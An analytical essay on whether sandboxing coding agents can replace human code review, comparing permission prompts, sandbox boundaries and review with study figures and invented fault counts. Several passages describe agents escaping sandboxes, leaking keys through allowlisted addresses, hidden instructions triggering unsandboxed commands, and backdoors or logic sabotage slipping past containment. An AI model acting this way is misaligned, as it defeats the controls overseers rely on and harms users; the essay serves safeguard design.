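# Can containment replace review when people stop reading what AI agents produce?

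## Review, containment and the claim that one can replace the other

A coding agent is an AI model that carries out a programming task over many steps, reading files, running commands, editing code and running tests until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. For decades, programmers have kept bad code out of their software through code review, which means reading one another's changes before accepting them. When agents arrived, people supervised them similarly, approving commands one at a time and reading the code that came out. Agents now issue commands and write code faster than people can read. Some developers have turned instead to containment, meaning technical limits on what an agent can reach that hold whatever the agent tries to do. They reason that an agent with nothing valuable in reach needs little supervision.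 Whether they are right depends on whether they mean approving commands or reviewing code.

### One task, from instruction to running software

Suppose a small online shop's invoices leave out the last item of long orders, and a developer asks an agent to fix the fault. The agent searches the shop's code for the part that builds invoices. Eventually it has to do something that changes the machine or interacts with the outside world, such as installing a missing software library. The software around the agent may then pause, show the developer the command and ask whether to allow it. This is called command approval, and the question is called a permission prompt. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), Claude Code launched with this arrangement, and the agent could read files freely but needed permission to write a file, run a shell command or use the network.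 Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a few harmless commands, such as one that only prints text, ran without a prompt.

The developer allows the installation. The agent finds a loop that stops one item too early, corrects it, adds a test and submits its work as a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch of a project into another. This gives a person a second chance to read, as a colleague opens the pull request, compares the old lines with the new ones and judges whether the change should go in. At Google, according to *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), the author looks over the change together with the results of automatic code analysis, reviewers comment on particular lines, the author revises or replies, and a reviewer marks the change "LGTM", for "looks good to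 me". One approval is usually enough. Once the change is merged into the shared code, the shop's servers start to run it and real customers get invoices from it.

A permission prompt is about whether an agent may run a particular command now, on a particular machine. The person answering has normally started the agent and is waiting for it to finish, and often has only a single line to read. A review is about code that may stay in the program for years. The reviewer has to work out what the change is for and what else depends on it, often without having seen the original instruction.

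Between human colleagues only the review matters, because nobody worries about what a colleague might do to the computer while writing code, but with an agent that worry is real. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a participatory design study of how developers review generated changes, treats it as a concern with no counterpart in peer review, because a poorly contained tool may also alter other files, add software libraries or run commands on the machine while preparing its change.

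Permission prompts and pull request review overlap when the agent needs permission to write a file, because the developer sees the new code at the prompt, a piece at a time. Anthropic's later set-up lets the agent write inside the project folder without asking, so the developer loses this early look at the code. The pull request may then be the first time anyone reads it.

### The vocabulary of containment

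Containment usually relies on a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files, network connections and credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems) the agent can use. The shop's sandbox might hold the invoice code and some invented test orders, but not the customer database or the developer's e-mail. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces these limits, so the agent cannot get past them by persuasion.

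Egress control limits which outside addresses the sandbox may contact. The permitted addresses form an allowlist, which for the invoice repair might contain only the site that supplies software libraries. Anthropic stresses that a sandbox needs both file limits and network limits. An agent with an open network connection could send out any secret key it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access could alter the system to regain network access.

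Engineers measure the harm still possible under containment by the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. The blast radius does not depend on how likely that damage is. An agent that can only read a database has a smaller blast radius than one that can also write to it, however well either behaves.

### What review is for

Code review began as a search for faults. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described formal inspections, in which a group went through code line by line in long meetings. Most companies now use a lighter form of review, which has the same aim and several others. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird asked managers and programmers at Microsoft why they reviewed code. Finding defects was the top reason, although few of the comments reviewers wrote were about defects. People also reviewed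 to make code more readable, to learn, to keep the team informed and to make sure that more than one person knew each part of the program. Managers wanted to prevent anyone from changing the code "secretly". At Google, an early employee told Sadowski and colleagues that catching bugs was welcome, but that the company had introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand.

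Shared understanding matters when the invoices go wrong on a Saturday night and someone has to know how they work. Developers have begun to describe its loss as a debt. A 2026 article from the technical publisher O'Reilly defines "cognitive debt" as the gap between a system's complexity and the team's comprehension of it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collects what practitioners write about the subject and reports the same complaint under the name "comprehension debt". One of its sources links the problem to responsibility: "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it." These are opinions from blogs and forums, so they are better evidence of what developers fear than of what has happened.

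Review also makes someone answerable for the change. The Linux kernel's rules for AI-assisted contributions, *AI Coding Assistants*, forbid agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. A human submitter has to add it, review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. The engineers in *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) felt accountable to their team when peers reviewed their work, but mainly to their own standards when a language model did.

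Review also guards against deliberate sabotage. SLSA's *Source*, part of a standard for protecting software on its way from author to user, requires at its highest level that two trusted persons agree to every change in a protected branch, and it defines a trusted person as a human. An organisation may exempt certain trusted robots, such as those that update dependencies. The rule prevents a single insider from slipping malicious code into the program, but it protects much less if the second person approves changes without reading them.

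Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents can serve all of these purposes in place of a human reader, and proposes that they explain each change on demand at the moment of merging. Monperrus grants that teams would lose some informal conversation and would need pair programming or mentoring to make up for it. The proposal also keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must bear legal accountability. It is coherent, but an explanation is little help on Saturday night if nobody has read it. Containment could take over at most the protective part of review, because egress rules don't help a team understand its own invoice code and a sandbox can't be accountable for a change.

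### The claim in its strongest form

The strongest argument for relaxing human oversight comes from Anthropic's account of how it contains its own products. Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage keeps growing because people give more capable agents more access. So the engineering problem is to cap the damage, and Anthropic sees two broad ways to do it.

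One approach is to have a person supervise the agent's actions. Users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic reports that they paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, an effect known as habituation. A prompt that people approve without reading still interrupts the work, and it makes the agent appear to be supervised when it isn't.

The other way is to limit what the agent can do. A limit in the operating system applies to the thousandth command just as it did to the first. It also works without anyone diagnosing the cause of a failure. A credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether because a user is careless, an attacker hides an instruction or the model pursues its goal in an odd way. The user needs no expertise either, which matters because many people cannot judge a shell command. Anthropic concludes, "A tight perimeter also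 means you can relax oversight." Its example is a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run unattended, without approval for each action.

This argument is strong for command approval, because the limits only have to work better than a tired person clicking "allow". Anthropic sells the agent, so it has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, but it also recommends overlapping defences and describes at length how some of its own boundaries failed.

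However, the account proposes relaxing only the permission prompt. It does not suggest that people merge code unread because an agent wrote it in a sandbox. Merging code unread on those grounds would need a separate argument.

Some writers want to end the reading of code, but none of the three considered here claims that a sandbox alone makes unread code safe. Ankit Jain, who runs a company that makes developer tools, goes furthest. *How to Kill the Code Review* sets the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans" and replaces the reader with five layers. One is narrow permissions, so that an agent repairing a date function can touch only that file and its test file. The others are competing attempts by several agents, automatic tests, acceptance criteria that humans write beforehand, and a separate agent that tries to find fault with the result. Jain still wants a human to review changes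 to login code or database structure. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Quality*, expects more checks to move into the agent's environment, but still reads code and chooses deliberately where constraints will do instead. Monperrus relies on agents that review code.

Two different uses of "blast radius" make replacing review with containment look like a smaller step than it is. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani writes that the amount of review a change needs depends almost entirely on its "blast radius", meaning what the change could break once it is in use. In Anthropic's account, the term means what the agent could break while it works. An agent in a sealed sandbox can break almost nothing while it works, but it can still write a payment function that could do enormous damage once in use, and tightening the sandbox would not reduce that risk.

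Anthropic's reasoning about fatigue applies to code as well as commands. People who tire of one-line prompts will probably tire of long code changes too, and practitioners in the collection by Agarwal and colleagues describe this happening. The reasoning about limits is harder to apply to code, because a sandbox protects by keeping the agent's work inside it, while a pull request is meant to move that work out. Once merged, the invoice code runs on the shop's servers with the shop's own access to orders and customers, and the limits placed on the agent no longer apply.

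### Harm during the run and harm carried by the output

An agent can therefore cause two kinds of harm. Harm during the run happens while the agent is working. For example, an agent asked to free up space on a full disk might delete the folder with the only copy of last year's accounts. Harm carried by the output happens later, when people use or run what the agent produced. For example, the agent might restore the missing line on the shop's invoices but also apply every discount twice, so that the shop undercharges its customers for a month before anyone notices.

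A sandbox without access to the accounts would have saved them. So would a developer who read the delete command before allowing it, but a reviewer reading the pull request the next morning would have been too late. In the discount case, containment would not have helped, because the agent's task was to edit the invoice code and no sensible boundary would have forbidden that. A prompt asking for permission to run the tests would not have revealed the problem either, but someone reading the change before the merge might have noticed it.

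Review offered only a chance of catching the double discount. Anthropic's case against permission prompts rests on how people actually respond to them, and code review should be judged the same way. If reviewers mostly miss faults like the double discount, or approve changes without opening them, little protection is lost when they stop reading, and containment has less to replace than its critics suppose. If they catch a good share of such faults, something else has to catch them once the reading stops. How much harm do people actually prevent by reading agent-written code? When they stop, does a limit on the agent's reach, or any other check, prevent that harm instead?

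## Which harms a boundary can stop and which leave with the output

Anthropic's guide to the sandbox in Claude Code describes a common form of containment in enough detail to follow a single command through it.

### How a sandbox handles a command

When the agent issues a shell command, Claude Code runs it within limits that the operating system enforces, using the Seatbelt framework on a Mac and the bubblewrap program on Linux. Any programs that the command starts inherit the same limits. By default, the command can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder. It can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the developer blocks them.

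The sandbox blocks writes to certain files even inside the project folder. Most are settings and scripts that Claude Code, the code editor or Git (which records the code's history) would later apply or run with the developer's full access. An agent that could edit them could give itself more access the next time the developer opened the project.

A command in the sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on requests. The proxy checks the name of the requested site against the allowlist, which starts out empty, and in the ordinary mode Claude Code asks the developer about each new site. The proxy does not normally decrypt traffic, so it filters messages by their address, not their contents. The agent sandbox in Microsoft's code editor, by contrast, leaves outgoing connections open until someone configures them, according to Visual Studio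 Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*.

The safest place for a credential is outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends running a proxy there that receives the agent's requests without a key, checks the destination, adds the key and forwards them, so the agent never holds the key. Claude Code on the web sends code to GitHub in much the same way, and this is how the agent's work normally leaves the sandbox. The agent has a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy, which checks that the changes are going to the branch configured for the task and then attaches the real credential.

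Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default and applies only to shell commands. Claude's tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, and hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set moments, have the developer's full access. If a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may also retry it outside, usually after someone approves, unless the developer has switched that option off. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore recommends a boundary around the whole agent and not just its commands.

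### Three designs and what each leaves exposed

Anthropic uses a different design for each of three products. In the claude.ai chat product, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files disappear when the session ends. A container gives a group of programs its own view of files and network, but it normally shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. Anthropic adds gVisor, a program that intercepts requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself, which makes flaws in the real kernel harder to exploit. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, gVisor adds almost no delay to pure calculation and makes simple kernel requests take twice as long, but programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. The agent can't reach the user's computer in this design, so it can't damage the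 computer or work on the files there.

Claude Code has to work on a developer's own files, so Anthropic gave it the operating-system sandbox, which adds little delay and cut permission prompts by 84%. The project folder stays exposed. Commands can also run outside the sandbox, because a process outside it determines whether the limits apply to each one. A careless approval, or a persuasive instruction hidden in something the agent reads, can lead that process to run a command without the limits.

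Claude Cowork, a desktop product for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel and files. Anthropic chose this stronger design because most Cowork users cannot judge a shell command. The only parts of the real computer visible from inside the machine are a folder the user chooses to share and Claude's own settings folder. The user can make the shared folder read-only, or allow writing but not deleting.

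A virtual machine takes time to start, and in Anthropic's first version any failure at start-up made the whole product unusable. Anthropic then moved the part of the agent that plans and talks to the user outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside. Isolation also shut out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Company administrators now retrieve event logs afterwards, which Anthropic concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

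Any of these boundaries can fail. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) relays a test in which a model skilled at hacking defeated an off-the-shelf virtual machine. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts how agents at OpenAI got out through the only network route they had. Even a boundary that never fails leaves the shared project folder open to the agent, because the agent's job is to edit that folder. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a small virtual machine for coding agents on the Mac, therefore aims to protect the host's running system and the files that the user has not shared.

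### Rules about places, not meanings

A sandbox's rules refer to things an operating system can identify, such as a folder, a program or a network address. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) lists the information available at each checkpoint. The sandbox can check only the location's permissions when an agent writes a file, and only the destination when the agent sends a message. A guard, a program that inspects the agent's proposed action before it runs, also receives the text of the message, although its rules may ignore it.

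Singh and Srinivasa tested the consequences with small coding tasks, some containing planted instructions to leak a made-up secret or change a protected file. They observed no harm with a tight sandbox, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another, because the rest required an upload and the sandbox had no network. They then added a program outside the sandbox to deliver uploads that the guard had approved. This allowed ordinary uploads, but also leaks to the same service, because the guard checked the address and not the contents.

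Prescribing exactly what an upload may contain could close this gap. In a very small trial, an exact template blocked both leaks but also rejected both harmless uploads, which differed from it only in formatting. A more tolerant version let the harmless uploads through and still blocked the leaks. The study used one model and a few dozen tasks, so its percentages mean little outside it, but the mechanism does not depend on the sample. Prescribing the contents works for a status report because someone can specify a correct one in advance, which nobody can do for code that does not exist yet.

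Better engineering can stop more of these harms, but not all of them. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a stricter boundary that checks the actual file or program behind each request instead of its name. It stopped 58 of 74 scripted attacks and held 14 for a person to decide, so it still relied on human judgement for about a fifth of them. The other 2 succeeded, and both sent a secret to an address that the rules allowed. The boundary also interfered with some ordinary work, allowing 43 of 46 routine operations but only 4 of 7 longer tasks to finish.

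A separate line of research asks how well monitoring holds up when the model itself may be working against its users.

### The payment service

The online shop from the earlier example repays customers in store credit, and its payment service keeps the balances. A developer asks an agent to add a feature that lets staff refund part of an order. The agent works in a sandbox where it can write only to the payment service's folder and contact only two sites, the one that supplies software libraries and the one that hosts the shop's code. The key to the live customer database stays outside the sandbox.

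**(a) Deleting files outside the folder.** The agent's tests fill up the disk, and it tries to make room by deleting the neighbouring folder with last year's accounts. The operating system blocks the deletion, whatever the agent's reason, because the agent has no write permission there. But the sandbox would not have protected the developer's unfinished work inside the payment folder, because the agent needs permission to change and delete files there.

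**(b) Sending out a key.** The agent tries to send the database key to an outside address. If the key never entered the sandbox, the agent can't send it. If the developer left a copy in a file that the agent can read, the proxy still blocks the message because the address is not on the allowlist. But the proxy would pass on a message containing the key if it went to the site that hosts the shop's code, which is on the allowlist. An outside report showed Anthropic that files could leave one of its own products through an approved address.

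**(c) Writing a faulty refund check.** The shop's rule is that a refund must be more than zero and no more than the customer paid, less any earlier refunds. The agent's check enforces only the upper limit. For an order of 100 euros, it accepts a refund of 50 and rejects one of 150, but it also accepts a refund of −50. A clerk who types refunds with a minus sign, as in some accounts, would take 50 euros from the customer's credit instead of adding 50, leaving the customer 100 euros short of the correct balance. The records would then show total refunds of −50, so the amount still refundable would rise to 150 euros on an order that cost 100.

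The sandbox's rules allow every step of this. The agent edits a file it has permission to edit. It runs its own tests, which cover only positive amounts, and they pass. It sends the change to the correct branch, and the proxy attaches the credential as usual. After the merge, the refund check runs on the shop's server with the same database key that the sandbox kept away from the agent.

Agents make mistakes of this kind. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a test with business software in which an agent was told to order only from American suppliers. It wrote code that guessed a supplier's country from the company's name when it could have checked the address. According to *Refunded but Rewarded* (2026), a study of cashback schemes, someone can exploit flaws in business logic while using a system as its interface allows, without malformed input or a breach of protocol.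 A traffic filter would find nothing unusual to block in such cases.

### Code that runs before anyone merges it

Some harm from the output can begin before the pull request. A project contains files that run when a developer builds the program, records a change in Git or opens the folder in an editor. If an agent alters one of these files inside the sandbox, it can cause harm on the developer's machine a few minutes later. Docker's sandboxes share the project folder directly with that machine by default, and Docker tells users to treat the changed files like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. Docker's *Workspace trust* also warns that Git hook scripts do not appear in the usual comparison of old and new code, so developers have to check them separately.

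A boundary can refuse writes to certain files, as Claude Code's does. This works for a script that the agent has no reason to change. But a task may require changing a build file or a test, and then, Commey writes, "only review of the change can judge it".

Developers can also keep all the agent's changes in a separate layer on the disk and inspect them before applying or discarding them, an option described in Anthropic's deployment guide. New code then can't take effect until the developer applies it, but a developer who applies every layer without looking gains almost nothing.

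### Harms set against safeguards

As with the accidental mistakes in the payment example, a boundary can stop some deliberate harms, while others leave with the output. A backdoor is code that deliberately gives someone hidden access or control, such as a login check that accepts one extra password. Logic sabotage is a deliberate change that makes a program give wrong results while appearing to work, such as a refund calculation that is slightly wrong for every tenth customer. The sandbox treats both as ordinary edits to a file in the project folder.

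The table assumes that the boundary holds and that people actually read what they are shown. "Can stop it" means a careful person has a chance of stopping the harm.

| Harm | Approving commands | Boundary around the agent | Reviewing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting files outside the project folder | Can stop it | Stops it | Too late |
| Deleting unfinished work inside the folder | Can stop it | Allows it, unless the folder is read-only or blocks deletion | Too late |
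| Sending a key to an unlisted address | Can stop it | Stops it | Too late |
| Sending a key to a permitted address | Can stop it | Stops it only if the key is out of reach | Too late |
| Altering a file that runs when a developer builds or opens the project | Small chance | Stops changes to known, protected files | Can stop it, if the review comes before the build |
| A wrong rule written by mistake, such as the refund check | Small chance | No effect | Can stop it |
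| A backdoor in the code | Small chance | No effect on the code | Can stop it, though the code may hide its purpose |
| Logic sabotage | Small chance | No effect on the code | Can stop it, though the results may look normal |

Command approval has a "small chance" in the lower rows because the prompt for a file edit shows the developer part of the new code.

### What happens to the total

A team that replaces human checks with a boundary gains protection against the harms in the upper rows but loses protection against those in the lower rows. The net result depends on how many faults fall in each group and how many of them people were catching before. The following example uses invented numbers to show the tradeoff.

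Suppose 10,000 changes introduce 100 faults, of which 40 take effect during the run and 60 are in the output. People stop 15% of the run-time faults by refusing commands and 40% of the output faults by reviewing code. The boundary stops 95% of the run-time faults and none of the output faults.

| Safeguards (all figures invented) | Faults left during the run | Faults left in the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
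| People alone | 34 | 36 | 70 |
| Boundary alone | 2 | 60 | 62 |
| Boundary and people | 1.7 | 36 | 37.7 |
| Boundary and code review, without command approval | 2 | 36 | 38 |

With people alone, 34 of the 40 (85%) and 36 of the 60 (60%) remain, for a total of 70. When the boundary replaces them, the total falls to 62, and a manager who tracked only that figure would call the change a success. But faults in the output rise from 36 to 60, an increase of two thirds, and these are the faults that reach customers.

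The bottom row shows the effect of each kind of human oversight separately. Once the boundary is in place, dropping command approval adds 0.3 faults per 10,000 changes, and dropping code review as well adds another 24. On these numbers, Anthropic's case for fewer permission prompts is sound.

The figure of 1.7 assumes that people would stop 15% of the faults that get past the boundary, just as they stop 15% of all faults during the run. They might stop fewer, because a fault that gets past may look harmless, like an upload to a permitted address. The figure could then rise to 2 at most, so the assumption hardly affects the total. Assuming independence would matter far more for two safeguards that both catch faults in the output, such as a human reviewer and an automated check that tend to miss the same things.

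Other inputs can reverse the result. The boundary stops 38 faults during the run, compared with 6 stopped by people, so it stops 32 more. Losing review lets 24 more faults through in the output. If reviewers caught 54% of output faults instead of 40%, losing review would let slightly more than 32 through, and the total would rise. The total would also rise with 20 faults during the run and 80 in the output, because the boundary would stop 16 more faults than people did, while losing review would let 32 more through.

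Counting faults also treats them all as equally bad. With the original numbers, the shop is worse off if the average fault in the output does over a third more harm than the average fault during the run. This is plausible, because someone usually notices a missing folder quickly, while a wrong refund rule can produce wrong refunds for months.

### Containing the software in use

The boundary in this calculation surrounds only the agent. A defender of containment can reply that the shop should limit the finished software too. This is a strong reply because companies already limit running programs in ways that do not depend on who wrote them.

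One way is to give each program narrow rights. The refund code could run as a separate service that can change store credit but cannot read passwords, delete customers or contact outside sites. A backdoor that tried to send customer data to a stranger would then fail for the same reason as the key in (b). These limits would not stop a backdoor that used the shop's ordinary login page, because customers need that page. The shop could also cap each refund and the daily total, which would limit the loss from any fault in the calculation.

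Rights can be narrower still. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do with it. Its example is an agent that has permission to call a booking system but no limit on whose reservation it can change. CoSAI wants every action tied to a particular actor, operation, resource and condition. If the shop applied this to its refund service, the service could change a customer's credit only for an order that customer had placed, so an error in the code could no longer credit one customer for another's purchase.

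Staged release limits how many people a fault reaches. The shop gives the new version to a small share of customers, watches for problems and then extends it to the rest. If the faulty check would cause 40 wrong refunds a day across all customers (another invented figure), a one-week trial on 1% of them would produce about three. That is a great improvement if someone notices one of the three. If nobody does, the shop releases the code to everyone and makes 40 wrong refunds a day.

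Rollback, or restoring the previous version, also depends on someone noticing the error. It prevents further errors but does not repair the balances the service has already changed, and the shop may never recover credit that customers have spent. Visual Studio Code's guide similarly warns that restoring files to an earlier state does not reverse an agent's network requests, deployments or changes to outside services.

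Companies can use monitoring software to detect a program that crashes, slows down or returns errors, and to trigger a rollback without waiting for a person. This monitoring would miss the faulty refund check, which promptly returns a number and records it in the right place.

Narrow rights have the same weakness. The refund service has to be able to change balances, and it may need to reduce them, for example to take back credit that a clerk gave to the wrong person. A 50-euro reduction that corrects a mistake uses the same right on the same database as one that makes a mistake. Telling them apart requires knowing what the shop owes the customer, which the permission system doesn't record.

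The shop can supply the missing information by stating its rule in a form a machine can apply. A database that refuses negative refunds would have stopped the clerk's error, whoever wrote the faulty check. *Anota* (2025) develops this idea into a tool. Developers add short notes to their code stating what the program must not allow, and the tool reports violations as the program runs. Combined with software that runs a program on many varied inputs, it found 43 known flaws and 22 previously unknown ones, all in popular open-source projects. Existing detectors tend to miss such flaws, according to *Anota*, because their general rules of thumb cannot capture what a particular application should do.

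Having agents work out the rules for themselves is harder. In *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), a benchmark of real flaws in business logic, agents failed in 1,353 of 1,584 attempts to find them. The most common reason, behind about 35% of the failures, was that the agent did not work out which users should be barred from which actions. In one case, from the code-hosting program Gitea, a collaborator with read-only access must not be able to obtain a release before it is published. A tester who doesn't know that rule may see the download work and not recognize it as a flaw.

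A written rule performs part of a reviewer's check on every later change, and it is more dependable than a tired reader for the cases it covers. But its author must have anticipated those cases. A database that rejects negative refunds will still accept a 50-euro refund for shoes the customer never returned.

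## What human reviewers catch when a fault is there to be found

Nobody can count the faults that reviewers miss in everyday work, because a missed fault stays hidden until it causes trouble. Researchers therefore plant a fault and count how many people find it. The share of known faults that people find is their catch rate. Experiments on permission prompts have used different people and tasks from experiments on code review. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), the two lines of research developed separately, although a developer using a coding agent now both approves its actions and reviews its code within one task.

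### Dangerous commands at the permission prompt

The main evidence on command approval comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

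The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a setting in which a classifier judges each action in the user's place, and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier alone stopped 800 commands, and the testers alone stopped 6. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
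|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the person to the check would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. To catch the extra six, the person would have had to look at every command the check allowed, which in ordinary work is nearly all of them.

People also did worse on the commands that the check missed, refusing only 5% of them, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the two kinds of failure had been unrelated, people would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed. The invented example of 10,000 changes assumed that failures by people and a sandbox were unrelated, which, as noted there, might be too generous. A classifier and a sandbox fail for different reasons, so Anthropic's figures don't settle whether that assumption holds for sandboxes, but they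 do suggest caution about multiplying two catch rates together.

Fatigue explains part of the testers' poor results. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the planted prompt, so some of the fall may reflect haste rather than fatigue, since testers who rush get through more prompts. Showing people fewer prompts might bring them back to 17%, but they would still approve about five dangerous commands in six.

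There is reason to think developers at work would do better than this, because the testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the check or the testers refused in the same experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

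Real prompts are probably harder to judge, because the planted command was plainly dangerous to anyone who read it and many real commands are not. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that did not tell users enough to decide. Its example is a prompt to run a project's set-up script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run, so a developer could read the whole prompt and still not know what would happen.

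None of this measures how well people read code. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, so 39% is not a catch rate, but the difference is a reason not to assume that the 13.6% measured for commands also holds for code.

### One planted fault, 146 reviewers

One of the best experiments on code review uses a fault much like the one in the shop's refund check. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues wrote a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays, and 146 people reviewed it online. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional programming experience. The researchers did not tell the reviewers that the study was about security.

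Each reviewer received one of two versions. In the first, the program pasted the user's text straight into a database query, so an attacker could enter text that the database would treat as instructions. This is SQL injection, a textbook fault. In the second, the program accepted a number without checking whether it was within limits, so a user could gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative one. The code on the screen contained everything a reviewer needed to find either fault.

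On the first pass, 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. (The article's prose gives 18% for the second figure, but its counts come to 21%.) The researchers then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and offered a second look. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 more found the unchecked number. Even after the warning, 60 people missed the fault, 45 of them in the group with the unchecked number.

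Both faults come from trusting the user's input, and similar checks would fix both. But SQL injection has a recognisable pattern. Reviewers who found it mostly said it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. Reviewers had to think of a negative value themselves to find the unchecked number, because nothing in the code suggested one.

Braz and colleagues also planted an ordinary bug, unrelated to security, and 76 of the 146 reviewers found it. Finding it made no measurable difference to whether a reviewer found the vulnerability. Those who missed the vulnerability were not simply idle, as many had been looking for other kinds of problems. One reviewer who looked again after the warning explained, "In the first review I was more inclined to look for code correctness."

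Reviewers often seem not to focus on security unless someone brings it up. Braz and Bacchelli asked 182 practitioners which issues they focused on in reviews, and only 9 named security (*Software Security during Modern Code Review*, 2022). Once prompted, 111 said they always considered security. Reviewers' comments fit the first answer better. Yu, Fu and colleagues found 614 comments about security defects among 432,585 in four large open-source projects, or about one in 700 (*Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, 2023). Their keyword search will have missed some, and nobody knows how many defects there were to comment on.

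According to Yu and colleagues, a follow-up experiment by Braz's group found that explicitly telling reviewers to focus on security greatly improved their chance of finding a vulnerability, while adding a checklist brought no further improvement. But the instruction can't supply knowledge that a reviewer lacks. In the 2021 experiment, 46% of those who had missed the SQL injection found it after the warning, compared with 13% of those who had missed the unchecked number.

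Some conditions in the experiment were more favorable to catching faults than those at work. The change was short and self-contained, and the researchers excluded people who skipped or skimmed the review. But the reviewers did not know the program and would not be affected by the result, and their reward was a five-dollar donation to charity.

In the invented example of 10,000 changes, people alone left 34 faults during the run, and a boundary alone left 62 faults in all. If reviewers catch 65% of the 60 faults in the output, people alone leave 55 faults in all, and if they catch 21%, about 81. Replacing people with a boundary therefore increases the total at the higher first-pass rate and reduces it at the lower. If a team already has the boundary, giving up review lets 39 more faults reach customers at the higher rate and about 13 more at the lower.

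### Reading what an agent wrote

Those reviewers were judging code that people had written. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising a coding agent. The 36 participants each used the agent for six small Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it had a silent fault, which passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions said that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

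Participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but they found and repaired only 28 of the 71 faults that didn't (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A team could not have used the reviewers' confidence to decide which changes needed a second reader.

Beginners resolved 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often handed long tasks to an agent were not measurably better at finding its mistakes than people who seldom did.

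On average, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to repairing the fault, so the difference alone doesn't show that slower reading catches more. Time spent without typing is a better sign of careful reading, and it made up 62% of the total for participants who caught the fault, compared with 43% for those who missed it.

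A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These are small numbers from different tasks, and over the whole experiment participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. If the effect is real, it makes agents that are usually right harder to supervise, because they seldom fail visibly enough to keep people careful.

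Feedback may have helped more. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had fared, and the catch rate for silent faults rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice could explain some of the rise. At work, a reviewer may wait months to learn that an approved change was faulty, or never find out.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions that were closer to ordinary work but give a rougher measure. Fourteen professional engineers used Google's Gemini to add a feature, start a project or repair a fault, and nobody told them to make the result secure. None mentioned security in their first instruction to the model. Two caught a security problem that the task had not mentioned.

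One of the two read the code for updating a user's profile and saw that it trusted the user ID in the incoming request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other finished the repair and then asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained. Its answer mentioned attacks that flood a server with requests, which the engineer had not considered. So only one of the fourteen found such a problem by reading the code.

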